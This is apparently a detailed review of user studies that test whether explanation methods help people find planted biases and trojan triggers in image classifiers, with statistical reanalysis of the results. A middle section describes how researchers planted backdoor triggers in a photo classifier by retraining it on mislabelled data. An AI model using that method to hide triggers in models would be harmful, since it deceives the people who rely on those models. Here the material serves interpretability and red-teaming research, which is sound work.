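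These p-values include a Holm-Bonferroni correction for eight tests. The correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 8, the next smallest by 7, and so on. If a corrected value would be lower than the one before it, the correction raises that value to match, which may explain why colour and background have the same p-value.

The reported significance for legs looks too strong. According to the percentages, 10 of 71 people got the legs wrong with the grid and none of 62 did with counterfactuals. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.002 before correction and 0.01 after it, so the difference is still significant. The paper doesn't name the test it used for single attributes, so the source of the discrepancy is unclear.

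### Hits and false alarms

Accuracy counts a missed bias, such as calling colour irrelevant, the same as a false alarm, such as calling the background relevant. It also favours people who tend to answer "relevant", since that is the right answer for three of the five attributes.

Separating hits from false alarms avoids this. The hit rate is the share of relevant attributes that people call relevant, and the false-alarm rate is the share of irrelevant attributes that they call relevant. The paper reports neither, but we can calculate both by converting its percentages back into numbers of people. With the grid, for example, 61 of the 71 people were right about the legs, 42 about colour and 66 about shape. That makes 169 hits out of a possible 213 (3 × 71), a hit rate of 79%.

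| Condition | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Share of all answers that were "relevant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction grid | 79% | 17% | 1.8 | 54% |
| Counterfactuals | 91% | 25% | 2.0 | 65% |
| Concepts | 37% | 75% | −1.0 | 52% |

The measure d′ (pronounced "d prime") comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. It is defined as

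d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. For the grid, the calculation is

d′ = z(0.793) − z(0.169) = 0.82 − (−0.96) ≈ 1.8

The theory assumes that each attribute gives the viewer some evidence, and that the viewer answers "relevant" when the evidence exceeds a personal threshold. A cautious person and a generous one can therefore have the same d′ but very different hit rates. A d′ of 0 means people can't tell relevant attributes from irrelevant ones, and a negative value means they tend to choose the wrong ones.

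By this measure, counterfactuals score slightly higher than the grid, but the difference could easily be chance. It is about 0.2, which is no larger than its standard error even if we treat all answers as independent. Most of the visible difference is in how readily people said "relevant". The extra "relevant" answers were all about legs, colour and background, so people were not simply readier to say it about everything.

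Which explanation is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Every 100 people made 62 misses and 34 false alarms with the grid, compared with 27 misses and 50 false alarms with counterfactuals. Someone looking for hidden biases can usually check a false alarm by running a few more pictures through the classifier, whereas a missed bias may stay hidden. On these averages, counterfactuals are the better choice unless a false alarm is more than about twice as bad as a miss.

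The values of d′ are only a rough summary, because pooling the answers hides differences between people. If half of a group knew every answer and the other half guessed, the pooled rates would be 75% hits and 25% false alarms, giving a d′ of 1.35, which describes neither half.

Pooling also hides differences between attributes. The grid's false-alarm rate of 17% combines 4% for the background with 30% for posture. For counterfactuals, the rates were similar, at 21% for the background and 29% for posture.

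Calculating d′ for each person would be better in principle but isn't practical with five questions. Anyone who identifies all three relevant attributes has a hit rate of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. Researchers can adjust such extreme rates slightly, but with so few questions the result would depend heavily on the adjustment. A study designed for this kind of scoring would ask each participant about several networks.

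### Changing the answer key

The key counts block shape as relevant, although two of the three measures of reliance barely distinguish it from attributes that have no link to the class. We can check how much this matters by rescoring the same answers with a different key, again using only the published percentages.

| How the key treats block shape | Prediction grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
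|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant (published key) | 81% | 85% | 32% |
| Not scored | 78% | 83% | 32% |
| Irrelevant | 64% | 68% | 39% |

The three conditions keep the same order however the disputed attribute is classified, but their absolute scores change. Reclassifying shape lowers the grid's score by 17 points, more than four times the difference between the grid and counterfactuals. A claim such as "people identify about 80% of attributes correctly" therefore depends partly on the answer key. We can't tell from the averages whether the difference between the grid and counterfactuals would become significant under another key, because that depends on each person's answers.

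The scores fall so far because almost everyone called shape relevant, 93% with the grid and 90% with counterfactuals. The images make this answer likely whether or not the classifier uses shape, because round blocks and outstretched legs tend to appear together. Sorting the images by the classifier's score would put most of the round animals at the Stretchy end even if the classifier used only the legs.

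Counterfactuals should separate the two attributes, but these changed the blocks almost as much as the legs. The high scores for shape therefore show that people noticed a pattern in the pictures, but not whether they learned anything about the classifier. Repeating the study with a second network that ignores shape would test this.

The scores for shape also varied between groups that saw the same type of explanation. Among people who saw a grid, 74% called shape relevant in the validation study, compared with 93% in the main study. The two groups' scores for the legs were almost identical. Small differences in the scores for a single attribute should therefore be given little weight.

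### Why people missed the colour bias

Two annotators sorted the participants' written reasons into categories. The reasons show how some of the errors arose, although people's explanations of their own answers aren't always accurate. Many participants found the task hard, and 71 said they were unsure.

A common mistake was to expect a relevant attribute to fit every picture. A participant who saw blue and red animals of both kinds reasoned that "If the color was relevant peeky/stretchy would be in one color". Most people who argued like this missed the colour bias, whichever explanation they saw. Others looked for tendencies. One person who was shown counterfactuals noted that Peekies were more likely to be blue, accepted that there were exceptions, and correctly concluded that colour might help the system decide.

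The mistake is understandable, because colour is linked to the class mainly among animals with ambiguous legs. Participants with the grid paid particular attention to the "very certain" and "unsure" columns. In the "very certain" columns, the legs are usually clear and colours are more mixed than they would be under a simple bias. The "unsure" column contains the animals for which colour matters most, but they all have similar scores, so there is little to compare. The colour bias would appear mainly as a gradual change in colour from column to column.

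A counterfactual row makes the same influence easier to see because the animal changes colour while most other things stay the same. People don't have to average over a mixed group of animals in their heads. This is probably why the score for colour rose so much.

At least 51 people used the grid's certainty labels in their reasoning, often to confirm or reject an idea. But 14 people were confused because the network placed some animals with clearly visible leg positions under "unsure". The network makes such errors partly because it responds a little to pose and background. To a viewer who expects a rule without exceptions, these errors look like evidence that the network doesn't rely on the legs.

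Schüßler sees this expectation as a general limit on explanations based on individual examples, because a network combines many clues and no single clue has to determine every prediction. A less idealised tutorial could counter the expectation by showing a bias that holds in, say, 70% of pictures and explaining why the exceptions do not disprove the bias.

### Why some people blamed the background

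The background was the only attribute on which people did clearly worse with counterfactuals than with the grid. Of those who saw counterfactuals, 13 wrongly called the background relevant, and 12 of them gave a visible change in it as their reason. Another nine noticed a change but thought it too slight to matter, and 29 considered the background irrelevant because, they wrote, it did not change.

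To check whether the background changed, Sixt and colleagues trained a second network, as an observer, to estimate the value of each attribute from a picture. They trained it on an unbiased set of Two4Two images, in which no attribute was linked to the class. They then applied it to long rows of counterfactuals covering 99% of the range of logits and recorded the difference between the highest and lowest value in each row.

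On average, the animal's colour changed by 0.440 and the background colour by 0.045. Both run from red to blue on nearly the same scale, so the background changed about a tenth as much. Some of the background change may be measurement error. The observer is typically off by about 0.01 for the background, and random errors increase the difference between the highest and lowest readings because that difference can't be negative.

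But the average also hides variation between rows, as the standard deviation was 0.044, almost as large as the average. Since no change can be below zero, some rows must have changed considerably more than others. This fits one participant's comment about seeing slight changes in perhaps a couple of rows.

How easily people can see a change also matters. The animal's tilt drifted too, by 0.186 on its own scale, but people called posture relevant no more often with counterfactuals than with the grid. The background fills much of the picture, so a faint colour change there may be easier to notice than a small rotation.

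The 12 people had grounds for their answers, because the background did change as the logit rose, and the network does react to it slightly. Schüßler points out that every feature is marginally relevant to such a model. But the counterfactuals did not show whether an influence was strong or negligible. The yes-or-no questionnaire made this worse, because participants had to decide for themselves how much change was enough.

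To reduce the false alarms about the background, researchers could tell participants that small side effects occur, show how much each attribute changed beside the row, or improve the counterfactuals. If these false alarms fell to the grid's level and nothing else changed, the average for counterfactuals would rise from 84.5% to about 88%, seven points above the grid's.

### Why concept explanations scored below chance

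People who learned nothing from the concept explanations should have got about half the answers right by guessing, and more than half right on the legs, which define the animals. The participants scored too far below 50% to have been guessing. More than half called the legs irrelevant, about two thirds rejected colour and shape, and 81% thought that the classifier used the background.

The written reasons offer a partial explanation. Thirty-eight participants expected the method to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently. One wrote that, if the legs mattered, only the legs and the neighbouring blocks of the spine should be highlighted, but "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". The participant sensibly concluded that the legs didn't matter, but this kind of picture can't show the right answer.

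The same reasoning could have led to the false alarms. If the highlights spilled over into the background, viewers may have concluded that the background mattered. Since the patterns were only weakly related to the logit, the animals in a row may also have shared a pose or a position. Twenty people in this condition based their answers on how often they saw evidence for an attribute, and in such rows they would often have counted evidence for the wrong attribute. Schüßler concludes that automatically discovered concepts may not mean anything to a person, even when they are consistent.

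Some evidence does not fit this account. Another participant said that in some rows the animal was highlighted "but not the background so it could be because of color, shape or rotation". Someone who thinks this would call the background irrelevant and might call colour and shape relevant, but most of the recorded answers in this condition are the opposite.

The answers in this condition may have been coded the wrong way round. Each condition had its own online survey, so a mistake could have affected only one group. Reversing the answers gives 54% correct for legs, 81% for the background and 68% for each of the other three attributes. The figures for the background and posture would then resemble those in the other groups.

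This is speculation, and the paper contains no sign of such an error. The annotators read everyone's reasons and would probably have noticed ratings that contradicted them. Many of the reasons are also consistent with the published scores. But comparing a few individual ratings with the reasons written beside them would easily settle the question, and is worth doing before building on the result.

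Concept explanations would come last in either case. With reversed answers they would average 68%, still 13 points below the grid, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large with groups of this size. The published scores suggest that concept explanations mislead people, while the reversed scores would mean only that they help less than sorted examples.

The published result applies to only one way of making and displaying concepts. The researchers chose a layer with a coarse grid of cells as a compromise between detail and meaning, and used patterns that were barely related to the classifier's output. A method that produced sharper highlights or more relevant patterns might do better, but it would still have trouble distinguishing colour from shape, because both occupy the same part of the picture.

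### Are counterfactuals and the grid equally good?

Sixt and colleagues wrote that counterfactuals performed similarly to the grid, which fairly describes the averages. The test does not support the stronger claim in Schüßler's dissertation that example images are "just as effective" for understanding a model.

The paper doesn't give the spread of individual scores, but if the standard deviation was 20 percentage points, the range of plausible differences (the 95% confidence interval) runs from counterfactuals being about 3 points worse to about 10 points better. Counterfactuals are therefore unlikely to be much worse overall. The study can't rule out an advantage of several points, partly because the groups were too small to detect one reliably.

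To show that two explanations are equally good for practical purposes, researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then test whether the whole plausible range of the difference lies within that limit. With a limit of 5 points in either direction, this study would fail this test, because its range extends well beyond 5 points in favour of counterfactuals.

The uneven exclusions add uncertainty in the other direction, since they may have created the observed lead.

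The result is even weaker evidence about counterfactuals in general. The averages were similar because people who saw counterfactuals found colour more often but also wrongly blamed the background more often. How these two effects balance depends on the questionnaire. Counterfactuals might have scored clearly higher if it had covered two hard-to-see biases and one irrelevant attribute, and lower if it had covered one bias and several irrelevant attributes that changed slightly. Sixt and colleagues note that other biases could be easier or harder to see, and that they don't know the best way to display each method.

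Even if the grid is not as good as counterfactuals, it has a practical advantage. It needs only a set of pictures and the classifier's scores, so it works even when the classifier's internal workings are secret. The counterfactuals in this study required a classifier built to be invertible. Schüßler recommends using example images whenever possible, largely because they are easy to produce. That is reasonable advice for a first look at a classifier. If someone suspects a subtle bias like the one in colour, the results for single attributes suggest that counterfactuals are worth the extra effort, though a preregistered study should confirm this first.

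### Later use of Two4Two

Sixt and colleagues released the images, the network, the tutorial videos and the survey, which makes the study unusually easy to repeat. But nine searches of preprints and the wider web found no replication of the main study and no new experiment with Two4Two from 2025 or 2026. The searches did not include a citation index, so a less prominent study may exist. The results so far come from the group that designed the dataset, and from a single trained network.

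The closest outside confirmation is *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, 2023), which Schüßler cites as a partial replication because it found that concepts offered no benefit over example images. The paper analyses four concept methods, particularly the images and concepts they use, and does not repeat the Two4Two experiment. Its result supports the claim that concepts don't beat examples, but it doesn't show whether concepts push people below chance or how counterfactuals compare with the grid.

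Replicating that comparison would be especially useful. The new study could keep the released network and answer key, leave shape unscored, and preregister colour and background as separate outcomes. If people again found the colour bias more often with counterfactuals and again blamed the background, planned tests would support both effects.

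## When the known bias is planted in photographs and scans

Semi-synthetic images are a compromise between the fully controlled images of Two4Two and ordinary photographs. Each is a real photograph or scan with an added artefact or a new background. Researchers know the correct answer only for what they added, so they can't ask people to mark a list of attributes as relevant or irrelevant. Instead, they have asked people whether they would sell the classifier, which of eight objects triggers it, or whether a black border affects it. The results depend heavily on which question researchers ask.

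Most of these tests date from 2020 to 2024 and used the explanation methods of the time, so they are better evidence about how people use explanations than about what current software can show them.

### Noticing the bias but not rejecting the classifier

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* first checked by computer whether heat maps mark a planted background. The researchers placed every bird in a set of photographs in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When shown only sky or bamboo, the network still chose the matching class 97% of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds.

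The researchers made heat maps with 15 methods and compared each map with an ideal one that marks the whole background and none of the animal. On their similarity scale, identical maps score 1 and a random map scores almost exactly 0. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. The researchers put more weight on a second comparison, in which every method scored at least 0.78. But they had weighted the ideal map by the heat map for the empty background, which seems to raise a method's score for matching its own output. The top method in this comparison scored 0.98, after scoring 0.075 in the first. Still, most of the maps did highlight the background, and someone looking at them could in principle have found the bias.

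The researchers then recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom had some experience with machine learning. They judged a different classifier, which sorted dogs into ten breeds and was trained on images that showed each breed in front of its own background. Participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For four breeds at a time, they saw the photograph, the predicted breed and a heat map, and rated whether the classifier was ready to be sold, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

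The study used three kinds of heat map. Gradient maps mark the pixels where a small change would alter the output most. SmoothGrad averages these maps over 50 noisy copies of the picture, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the picture. The table gives the median ratings, with the means in brackets.

| Heat map | Normal classifier | Biased classifier |
|---|---|---|
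| Gradient | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

The researchers concluded that people were uncertain about the biased classifier and did not convincingly reject it. Participants rejected a classifier trained on random labels much more firmly, but they based that judgment on the wrong breeds it named. The biased classifier was unlikely to make such mistakes because the researchers tested it on dogs in front of their usual backgrounds. The heat map was therefore the main clue, and most participants said it did not highlight what they expected.

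The average ratings evidently depended a great deal on the type of heat map, which suggests a more mixed result than "uncertain". With Gradient and SmoothGrad maps, ratings fell by 1.5 and 1.8 points when the classifier was biased, large drops on a five-point scale. With Integrated Gradients, people rated the biased classifier slightly higher than the normal one.

It is also unclear whether the maps caused the drop, because no group judged the classifiers without them. The pictures differed too, and a tester who sees a pug on a motorway and a Saint Bernard by a waterfall may hesitate regardless of what the heat map highlights.

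### With and without a warning

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* added a control group that saw only predictions. It also addressed a weakness of earlier demonstrations, in which the people using the explanations often already suspected the bias. In the paper's example, an engineer receives a finished classifier for knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. To imitate this situation, the researchers told one group of participants about possible artefacts and didn't tell the other.

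The 200 participants ranged from machine-learning researchers (30) to people with no knowledge of the field (52). They rated dog-breed classifiers, some of which, according to the spurious score, relied on a planted artefact. The paper's classifiers for X-rays of hands and knees were tested only by computer, so its results for people cover only photographs.

Participants outside the control group saw one of three explanations. One was SmoothGrad. Another ranked the training images by influence, meaning how much the classifier's error on a given picture would change if a training image had been given more weight. If the top-ranked images for a dog with a tag mostly show tags too, the viewer may suspect that the classifier relies on the tag.

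The third explanation, TCAV, scores how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user supplies. The user collects pictures that contain the concept, such as photographs with a tag. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the network's internal activity for these pictures from its activity for others. The weights of this linear classifier give a direction v, and the sensitivity for one picture is

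sensitivity = v · ∇f(h)

where h is the network's internal activity for the picture, f is the logit of the class in question, and ∇f(h) describes how that logit changes as h changes. A positive value means that slightly more of the concept would raise the logit. Unlike the automatically discovered concepts in the Two4Two study, these have names, and a concept can be a colour as easily as a body part. But TCAV scores only the concepts that it receives, so somebody has to think of the tag first.

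Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use. These are the medians:

| Explanation | Blinded, normal classifier | Blinded, biased classifier | Informed, normal classifier | Informed, biased classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

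The researchers concluded that blinded participants did not conclusively reject biased classifiers with any method, and that informed participants did so only with TCAV. This fits how TCAV works, because people who have been warned about a tag know which concept to look at.

However, the same medians could also mean that the warning made people who saw TCAV scores more cautious in general. A useful explanation should lead people to rate the biased classifier lower than the normal one. In both the informed and blinded groups, that gap was one point with TCAV and SmoothGrad and zero with influence rankings, so the warning did not widen it for any explanation. With TCAV, informed participants rated both classifiers a point lower than blinded participants did, which brought the biased classifier's already lower rating down to 2.

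Two of the explanations also helped blinded participants slightly. Without explanations, they gave both classifiers a 4, but with SmoothGrad or TCAV they gave the biased one a 3. That small drop wouldn't stop many people from using the classifier.

A few people can move a median on a five-point scale by a whole point. Informed participants who saw only predictions gave the biased classifier a higher median rating, 4 against 3, which is probably chance. The individual ratings would show whether the warning changed the gap between the two classifiers' ratings by less than a point. Until someone analyses them, the study is good evidence that these explanations rarely made people reject a biased classifier, but much weaker evidence that a warning helps people tell the two kinds of classifier apart.

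### What a deployment rating measures

How people rate a classifier for deployment depends on what they noticed and how much they mind it. As the Two4Two pilots showed, people may accept a classifier they know is biased. They may also give a classifier a rating of 2 because a heat map looks messy or one dog has the wrong label, without noticing the tag.

It is also unclear where rejection begins on such a scale. The study with 54 people interpreted a median of 2 for the biased classifier as uncertainty, while the later study with 200 people, which shares several authors with the first, interpreted a median of 2 as rejection. The later study compared ratings with a control group, so it has better grounds for its conclusion.

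Participants in both studies also gave reasons for their ratings. Counting how many blinded participants mentioned the artefact, as the husky study did with snow, would have measured detection more directly.

### Choosing the planted feature from a list

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, asked people to identify the planted feature itself. They worked with trojans, which are planted links between a trigger in the picture and a wrong class. To plant them, they took a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and trained it further on data in which a small share of the pictures contained a trigger and had the wrong label. There were twelve triggers of three types:

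| Type of trigger | Example | How often the four triggers of this type worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the picture | A wallet with a green star becomes an "orangutan" | 92% to 98% |
| Style applied to the whole picture | A piggy bank in a jellybean texture becomes a "ruler" | 82% to 100% |
| Object that was already in the photograph | Any picture with a fork becomes a "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

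For the last type of trigger, the researchers changed only the labels, not the pictures. These triggers are the most like biases that arise by accident. For example, a network trained on ordinary photographs also learns to associate forks with other things, usually food.

The participants saw images that software had synthesised to push the network towards the wrong class, rather than photographs containing the triggers. This imitates a situation in which the test data don't contain the feature that causes the failure, so examining predictions or heat maps for those data can't reveal it. For example, a fork is the trigger that makes the network classify an image as a cicada. Images synthesised to produce the cicada classification can reveal this trigger if they look like forks.

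Casper and colleagues compared nine such tools, including two of their own. Each tool produced 100 images per trigger, and participants saw the ten that worked best. They then chose the trigger from eight options of similar colour or meaning. Each tool had its own group of 100 participants, and another 100 saw the images from all nine tools together, for a total of 1,000 people.

No single tool helped people choose correctly more than half of the time. The best reached 49%, according to the researchers' later report, whereas guessing would give 12.5%. We can correct for guessing as before, this time with eight options:

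k = (0.49 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) ≈ 0.42

So if those who didn't know had guessed evenly, people would have recognised the trigger about 42% of the time.

The most successful tools built on a method called robust feature-level adversaries. This method adjusts the inner workings of an image generator until it draws a patch that makes the network choose the wrong class wherever the patch appears. The generator has learned what real things look like, so its patches tend to resemble objects instead of noise. One of the new tools, SNAFUE, replaces the synthetic patches with pieces of real photographs. It searches 265,457 pieces for those that produce similar activity in the network, then keeps the ten that most effectively cause the misclassification. A tool that visualised the output for the wrong class also did well when it used a particular way of drawing images. Tools that visualised individual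 neurons did worse, probably because a trigger is spread over many neurons and each neuron also responds to other things.

Showing people the images from all nine tools gave the best result, though not by a statistically significant margin. Different tools succeeded with different triggers, and nobody could predict which tool would work for which trigger.

These percentages may partly reflect guessing, because participants had to choose one of the eight options even if the images looked like noise to them. Casper and colleagues suspect that one tool's noise resembled the correct answer more than the alternatives, which would have made a useless tool look partly successful. A "none of these" option would have helped. The participants also never judged a network without a trojan, so the study didn't measure false alarms. The link between a trigger and its class is usually very strong, which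 may make trojans easier to find than accidental biases.

### Finding a secret trigger

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four entries to a competition that used the same network. For each entry, 100 people viewed the images or captions. One entry, a refined version of the earlier generator method, set a new record.

The second part of the competition came closer to real discovery because the organisers kept the network's four further triggers secret: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Five teams tried to name them by any method they liked, without a list of options. They got 15 of 20 guesses right, and two teams found all four. This shows that people can identify a planted feature that nobody has described to them. However, the teams were specialists who knew that a trigger existed, so their success doesn't show how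 well ordinary users would do.

Both successful teams compared the trojaned network with a clean one. One team used TextCAVs, a variant of TCAV that needs a word for each concept instead of example pictures. A language model supplied a long list of words related to the network's classes, and the software ranked them by how much more the trojaned network reacted to each one than the clean network did. This removes much of the need to think of the right concept in advance, which limited TCAV in the study with the warning. However, it requires a clean network, which a company that has trained a single classifier on its own biased data usually doesn't have.

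### Visible artefacts and artefacts with no clear place

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* compared a visible tag with a subtle background blur in computer tests. It measured how closely a biased classifier's heat maps matched an ideal map that marks only the artefact. The table gives the range over four methods, on the same similarity scale as before.

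| Images | Tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.13 to 0.21 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.13 to 0.31 |
| Dogs | 0.71 to 0.88 | 0.29 to 0.35 |

Heat maps marked the tag fairly well and the blur poorly. This result is weaker because another table in the appendix gives conflicting scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for blur in hand X-rays, apparently for the same comparison. However, the TCAV results agree with the first table. TCAV could detect reliance on the tag and the stripe but did poorly on the blur, even when the researchers tested for it explicitly.

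A heat map can highlight the tag even when the classifier ignores it, so the good scores for the tag are less useful than they look. The researchers also made heat maps for normal classifiers, which ignore the tag, on pictures that contained one. For dogs, these maps matched the ideal with scores of 0.73 to 0.81, about as well as the maps of classifiers that did rely on the tag. A viewer who trusts the maps would therefore suspect normal classifiers as well as biased ones.

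Casper and colleagues found a possible reason. They tested 16 heat-map methods on pictures with patch triggers and compared them with a simple edge detector, which marks outlines without using the network. On average, ten of the methods did no better than the edge detector, and five did only modestly better. A tag has sharp edges, so a map that mainly follows edges will highlight it whether or not the network relies on it. The remaining method, occlusion, covers parts of the picture one at a time and records how the output changes. It consistently beat the edge detector.

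A blinded user of heat maps also faces a simpler obstacle, which is that a map can highlight a tag only in a picture that has one. Someone who happens to check a biased classifier only on pictures without tags will see nothing that points to a tag.

Software that finds concepts automatically does not reliably solve this problem, because it has to pick out the artefact as a separate piece of the picture. Several programs the researchers tried for cutting pictures into segments isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and failed with the stripe and the blur.

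The results for people fit this pattern, but suggest that "visible" is not quite the right word. In the trojan benchmark, no tool reliably helped participants identify the style triggers, and these remained hard to identify in the 2024 competition, even though a jellybean texture on a piggy bank, for example, is easy to see. Across the two projects, several tools did help people identify the patches and the objects.

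The strength of the network's reliance doesn't explain the difference either. The style triggers changed the prediction in 82% to 100% of cases and the objects in fewer than half, yet people found the objects more easily. This may be because a fork has an outline and a place in the picture, whereas a texture spreads over everything. A Stretchy's legs and its colour differ in the same way. Most of the tools also work by drawing patches or objects, so their images may never have shown the style recognisably. Casper and colleagues leave open whether the tools failed to show the styles or people failed to recognise them.

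If participants guessed on the four style triggers, the best tool's 49% overall would imply about 67% on the other eight. An average over all types of artefact can therefore make a tool look mediocre when it is good for detecting one kind of bias and useless for another.

### Asking whether one artefact matters

In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) trained one network to use a thick black border around photographs and another that did not use it. Participants, who knew about the border, saw explanations for pictures that had one and answered yes or no to whether the border affected the prediction.

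Five groups of 25 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk each saw explanations from a different method. Four of the methods produced ordinary heat maps. The fifth, concept relevance propagation (CRP), splits a heat map into several, one for each internal feature that contributed to the prediction. Next to each map, it shows parts of other pictures in which the same feature mattered most. A viewer can see which parts of the image the network used and get an idea of what it detected there.

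Because one of the two networks ignored the border, this study could measure false alarms as well as hits. The paper gives the rates for three of the methods in its text, from which we can calculate d′:

| Explanation | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89% | 27% | 1.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 75% | 47% | 0.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 54% | 50% | 0.1 |

With Integrated Gradients, people did no better than guessing. The same method had failed to separate the biased classifier from the normal one in the study with 54 people. With Grad-CAM, people found the border in three quarters of cases but also suspected it in almost half of the cases where it had no effect. A study that tested only the biased network would have missed these false alarms and made Grad-CAM look considerably better than it was.

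People's confidence and clarity ratings were poor indicators of how well they understood the network. Those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident (about 77%) and rated its maps among the clearest. People understood the network best with CRP but rated it the least clear, perhaps because it shows much more material.

The study is small, with 25 people per group. Achtibat and colleagues write that they chose this number so that the differences would be significant. That is sound if they calculated it beforehand, but if they added people until the differences became significant, the p-values are too low. The gap between CRP and the other methods is large enough that this probably doesn't change their order, but a preregistered repeat would show whether it does.

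The result also applies only to people who know what to look for, a limitation that Achtibat and colleagues say future studies should examine. Someone without the hint might study the maps of a dozen internal features without thinking of the border.

### Rating a written report

*DEXTER* replaces the maps with text. It searches for words that make an image generator produce pictures the classifier confidently assigns to a class. It generates 50 such pictures, and a language model captions them and then writes a report on the classifier's biases from the captions alone.

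The researchers tested the reports on two classifiers that separate people in their twenties from people in their fifties. They planted a gender bias in one by including more men among the young faces and more women among the older ones. The other had equal numbers of men and women. On average, the 100 participants rated the reports on the biased classifier 4.20 out of 5 for the younger class and 4.10 for the older class. The reports on the balanced classifier averaged 3.89 and 3.88.

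These marks are good, but participants only had to check the report against a bias they had been told about. The question stated, for example, that the classifier had a gender bias because of too many men, and asked whether the report correctly identified this. Participants in the study with 200 people were told much less, only that there might be a problem.

Whether the reader already knows the planted bias matters because the reports mention other features too. One report on the older class lists mostly female faces, but also youthful looks, lighter skin and serious expressions. A reader who knows about the gender bias will find it in this list and give the report a high mark, but one who doesn't would have to decide which of the four to believe. The experimenters know the truth only about gender, so they can't tell whether the other three are false alarms or real biases in the classifier.

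To test detection, the researchers could ask participants to read a report without knowing which classifier it describes, then say whether the training data contained equal numbers of men and women. This would be a small change, since they already had two reports of each kind. Higher pay would also help, because $0.50 for about ten minutes, or roughly $3 an hour, gives workers little reason to read four reports closely.

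### What made the difference

The studies differ in so many ways that comparing their headline results can be misleading, and comparisons within a study are more reliable. For example, people using CRP detected a border 89% of the time, while people using the best synthesis tool identified 49% of the triggers. But the CRP group chose between two answers about an artefact they already knew about, while the other group chose between eight answers.

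By that standard, the evidence is strongest that the kind of artefact matters. Each participant in the trojan benchmark used a single tool to answer the same question about patches, styles and objects, and styles were the only kind for which every tool failed. The evidence on blur is weaker because it comes from computer tests. The published ratings from the study with 200 people don't separate the tag, the stripe and the blur, so we can't tell whether participants also found the blur harder.

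Only one of these studies varied whether people received a warning. The warning lowered some ratings but did not make people better at telling biased classifiers from normal ones. In the tests with better results, everyone knew at least that there was something to find. This knowledge plausibly helped, but none of these tests had a comparison group without it.

Nobody has asked the same people two different questions about the same classifier. A new study could do this cheaply. Blinded participants would first describe in their own words what the classifier relies on, then judge a list of possible artefacts, including some that the classifier ignores, and finally say whether they would use the classifier. The questions would have to come in this order because the list reveals the candidate artefacts.

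## Replacing the participants with a trained model or an AI agent

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes studies with people as expensive, hard to scale up and hard to reproduce. Researchers would also need a new study after every change to an explanation method. Software can read the explanations in place of a person, or skip them and experiment on the classifier directly. It can also mark written answers. But none of this is quite what a participant does, so a good score for the software may be weak evidence of how people would perform.

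### Training a second model to read the explanations

In 2022, Cardozo and colleagues introduced the Explainer Divergence Score (EDS). A second model looks at an explanation and has to say whether it came from a biased classifier or a clean one. For one artefact, such as a small square in the corner of the picture, the procedure is:

1. Train 100 classifiers on images in which the artefact accompanies one class, and 100 on clean images. Start each from different random weights.
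2. Reserve 30 classifiers of each kind for the final test.
3. Pick a new image and one of the other 140 classifiers at random, produce an explanation, and label it "biased" or "clean". Repeat this many times.
4. Train the second model to predict the label from the explanation.
5. Test it on explanations from the 60 reserved classifiers, again using new images. The share it gets right is the EDS, and 0.5 is chance.

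If the second model is trained on only one classifier of each kind, it could learn the quirks of those two networks instead of the signs of a bias. Testing it on unseen classifiers guards against this.

Cardozo and colleagues tried three types of explanation on dSprites and 3dshapes, a set of rendered solid objects. The explanations were heat maps from Integrated Gradients, influential examples (the training images that most affected a prediction), and concepts (properties, such as shape, that software extracted from the classifier's internal activity).

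| Images | Artefact | Heat maps | Influential examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites | Stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites | Noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes | Square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The margins of error are at most 0.04, so every score is above chance. Influential examples did best on dSprites, while heat maps did best on 3dshapes, so a ranking from one set of images may not hold for another.

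These scores are for one explanation at a time, but a user would normally see several. If the second model's errors were independent, a majority vote over five explanations would raise accuracy from, for example, 80% to 94%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because explanations from the same classifier are likely to be misleading in the same way.

The "divergence" in the name comes from information theory. With an ideal second model, the average loss in bits would be

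loss = 1 − D

where D, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the explanations from biased classifiers differ from those of clean ones. It is 0 if both kinds of classifier produce the same mix of explanations, and 1 if the two mixes don't overlap at all. In practice the second models were rarely good enough for this formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. This makes a low score ambiguous. The explanations may contain no information about the bias, or the second model may be too weak to extract it.

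### Information that people may not be able to use

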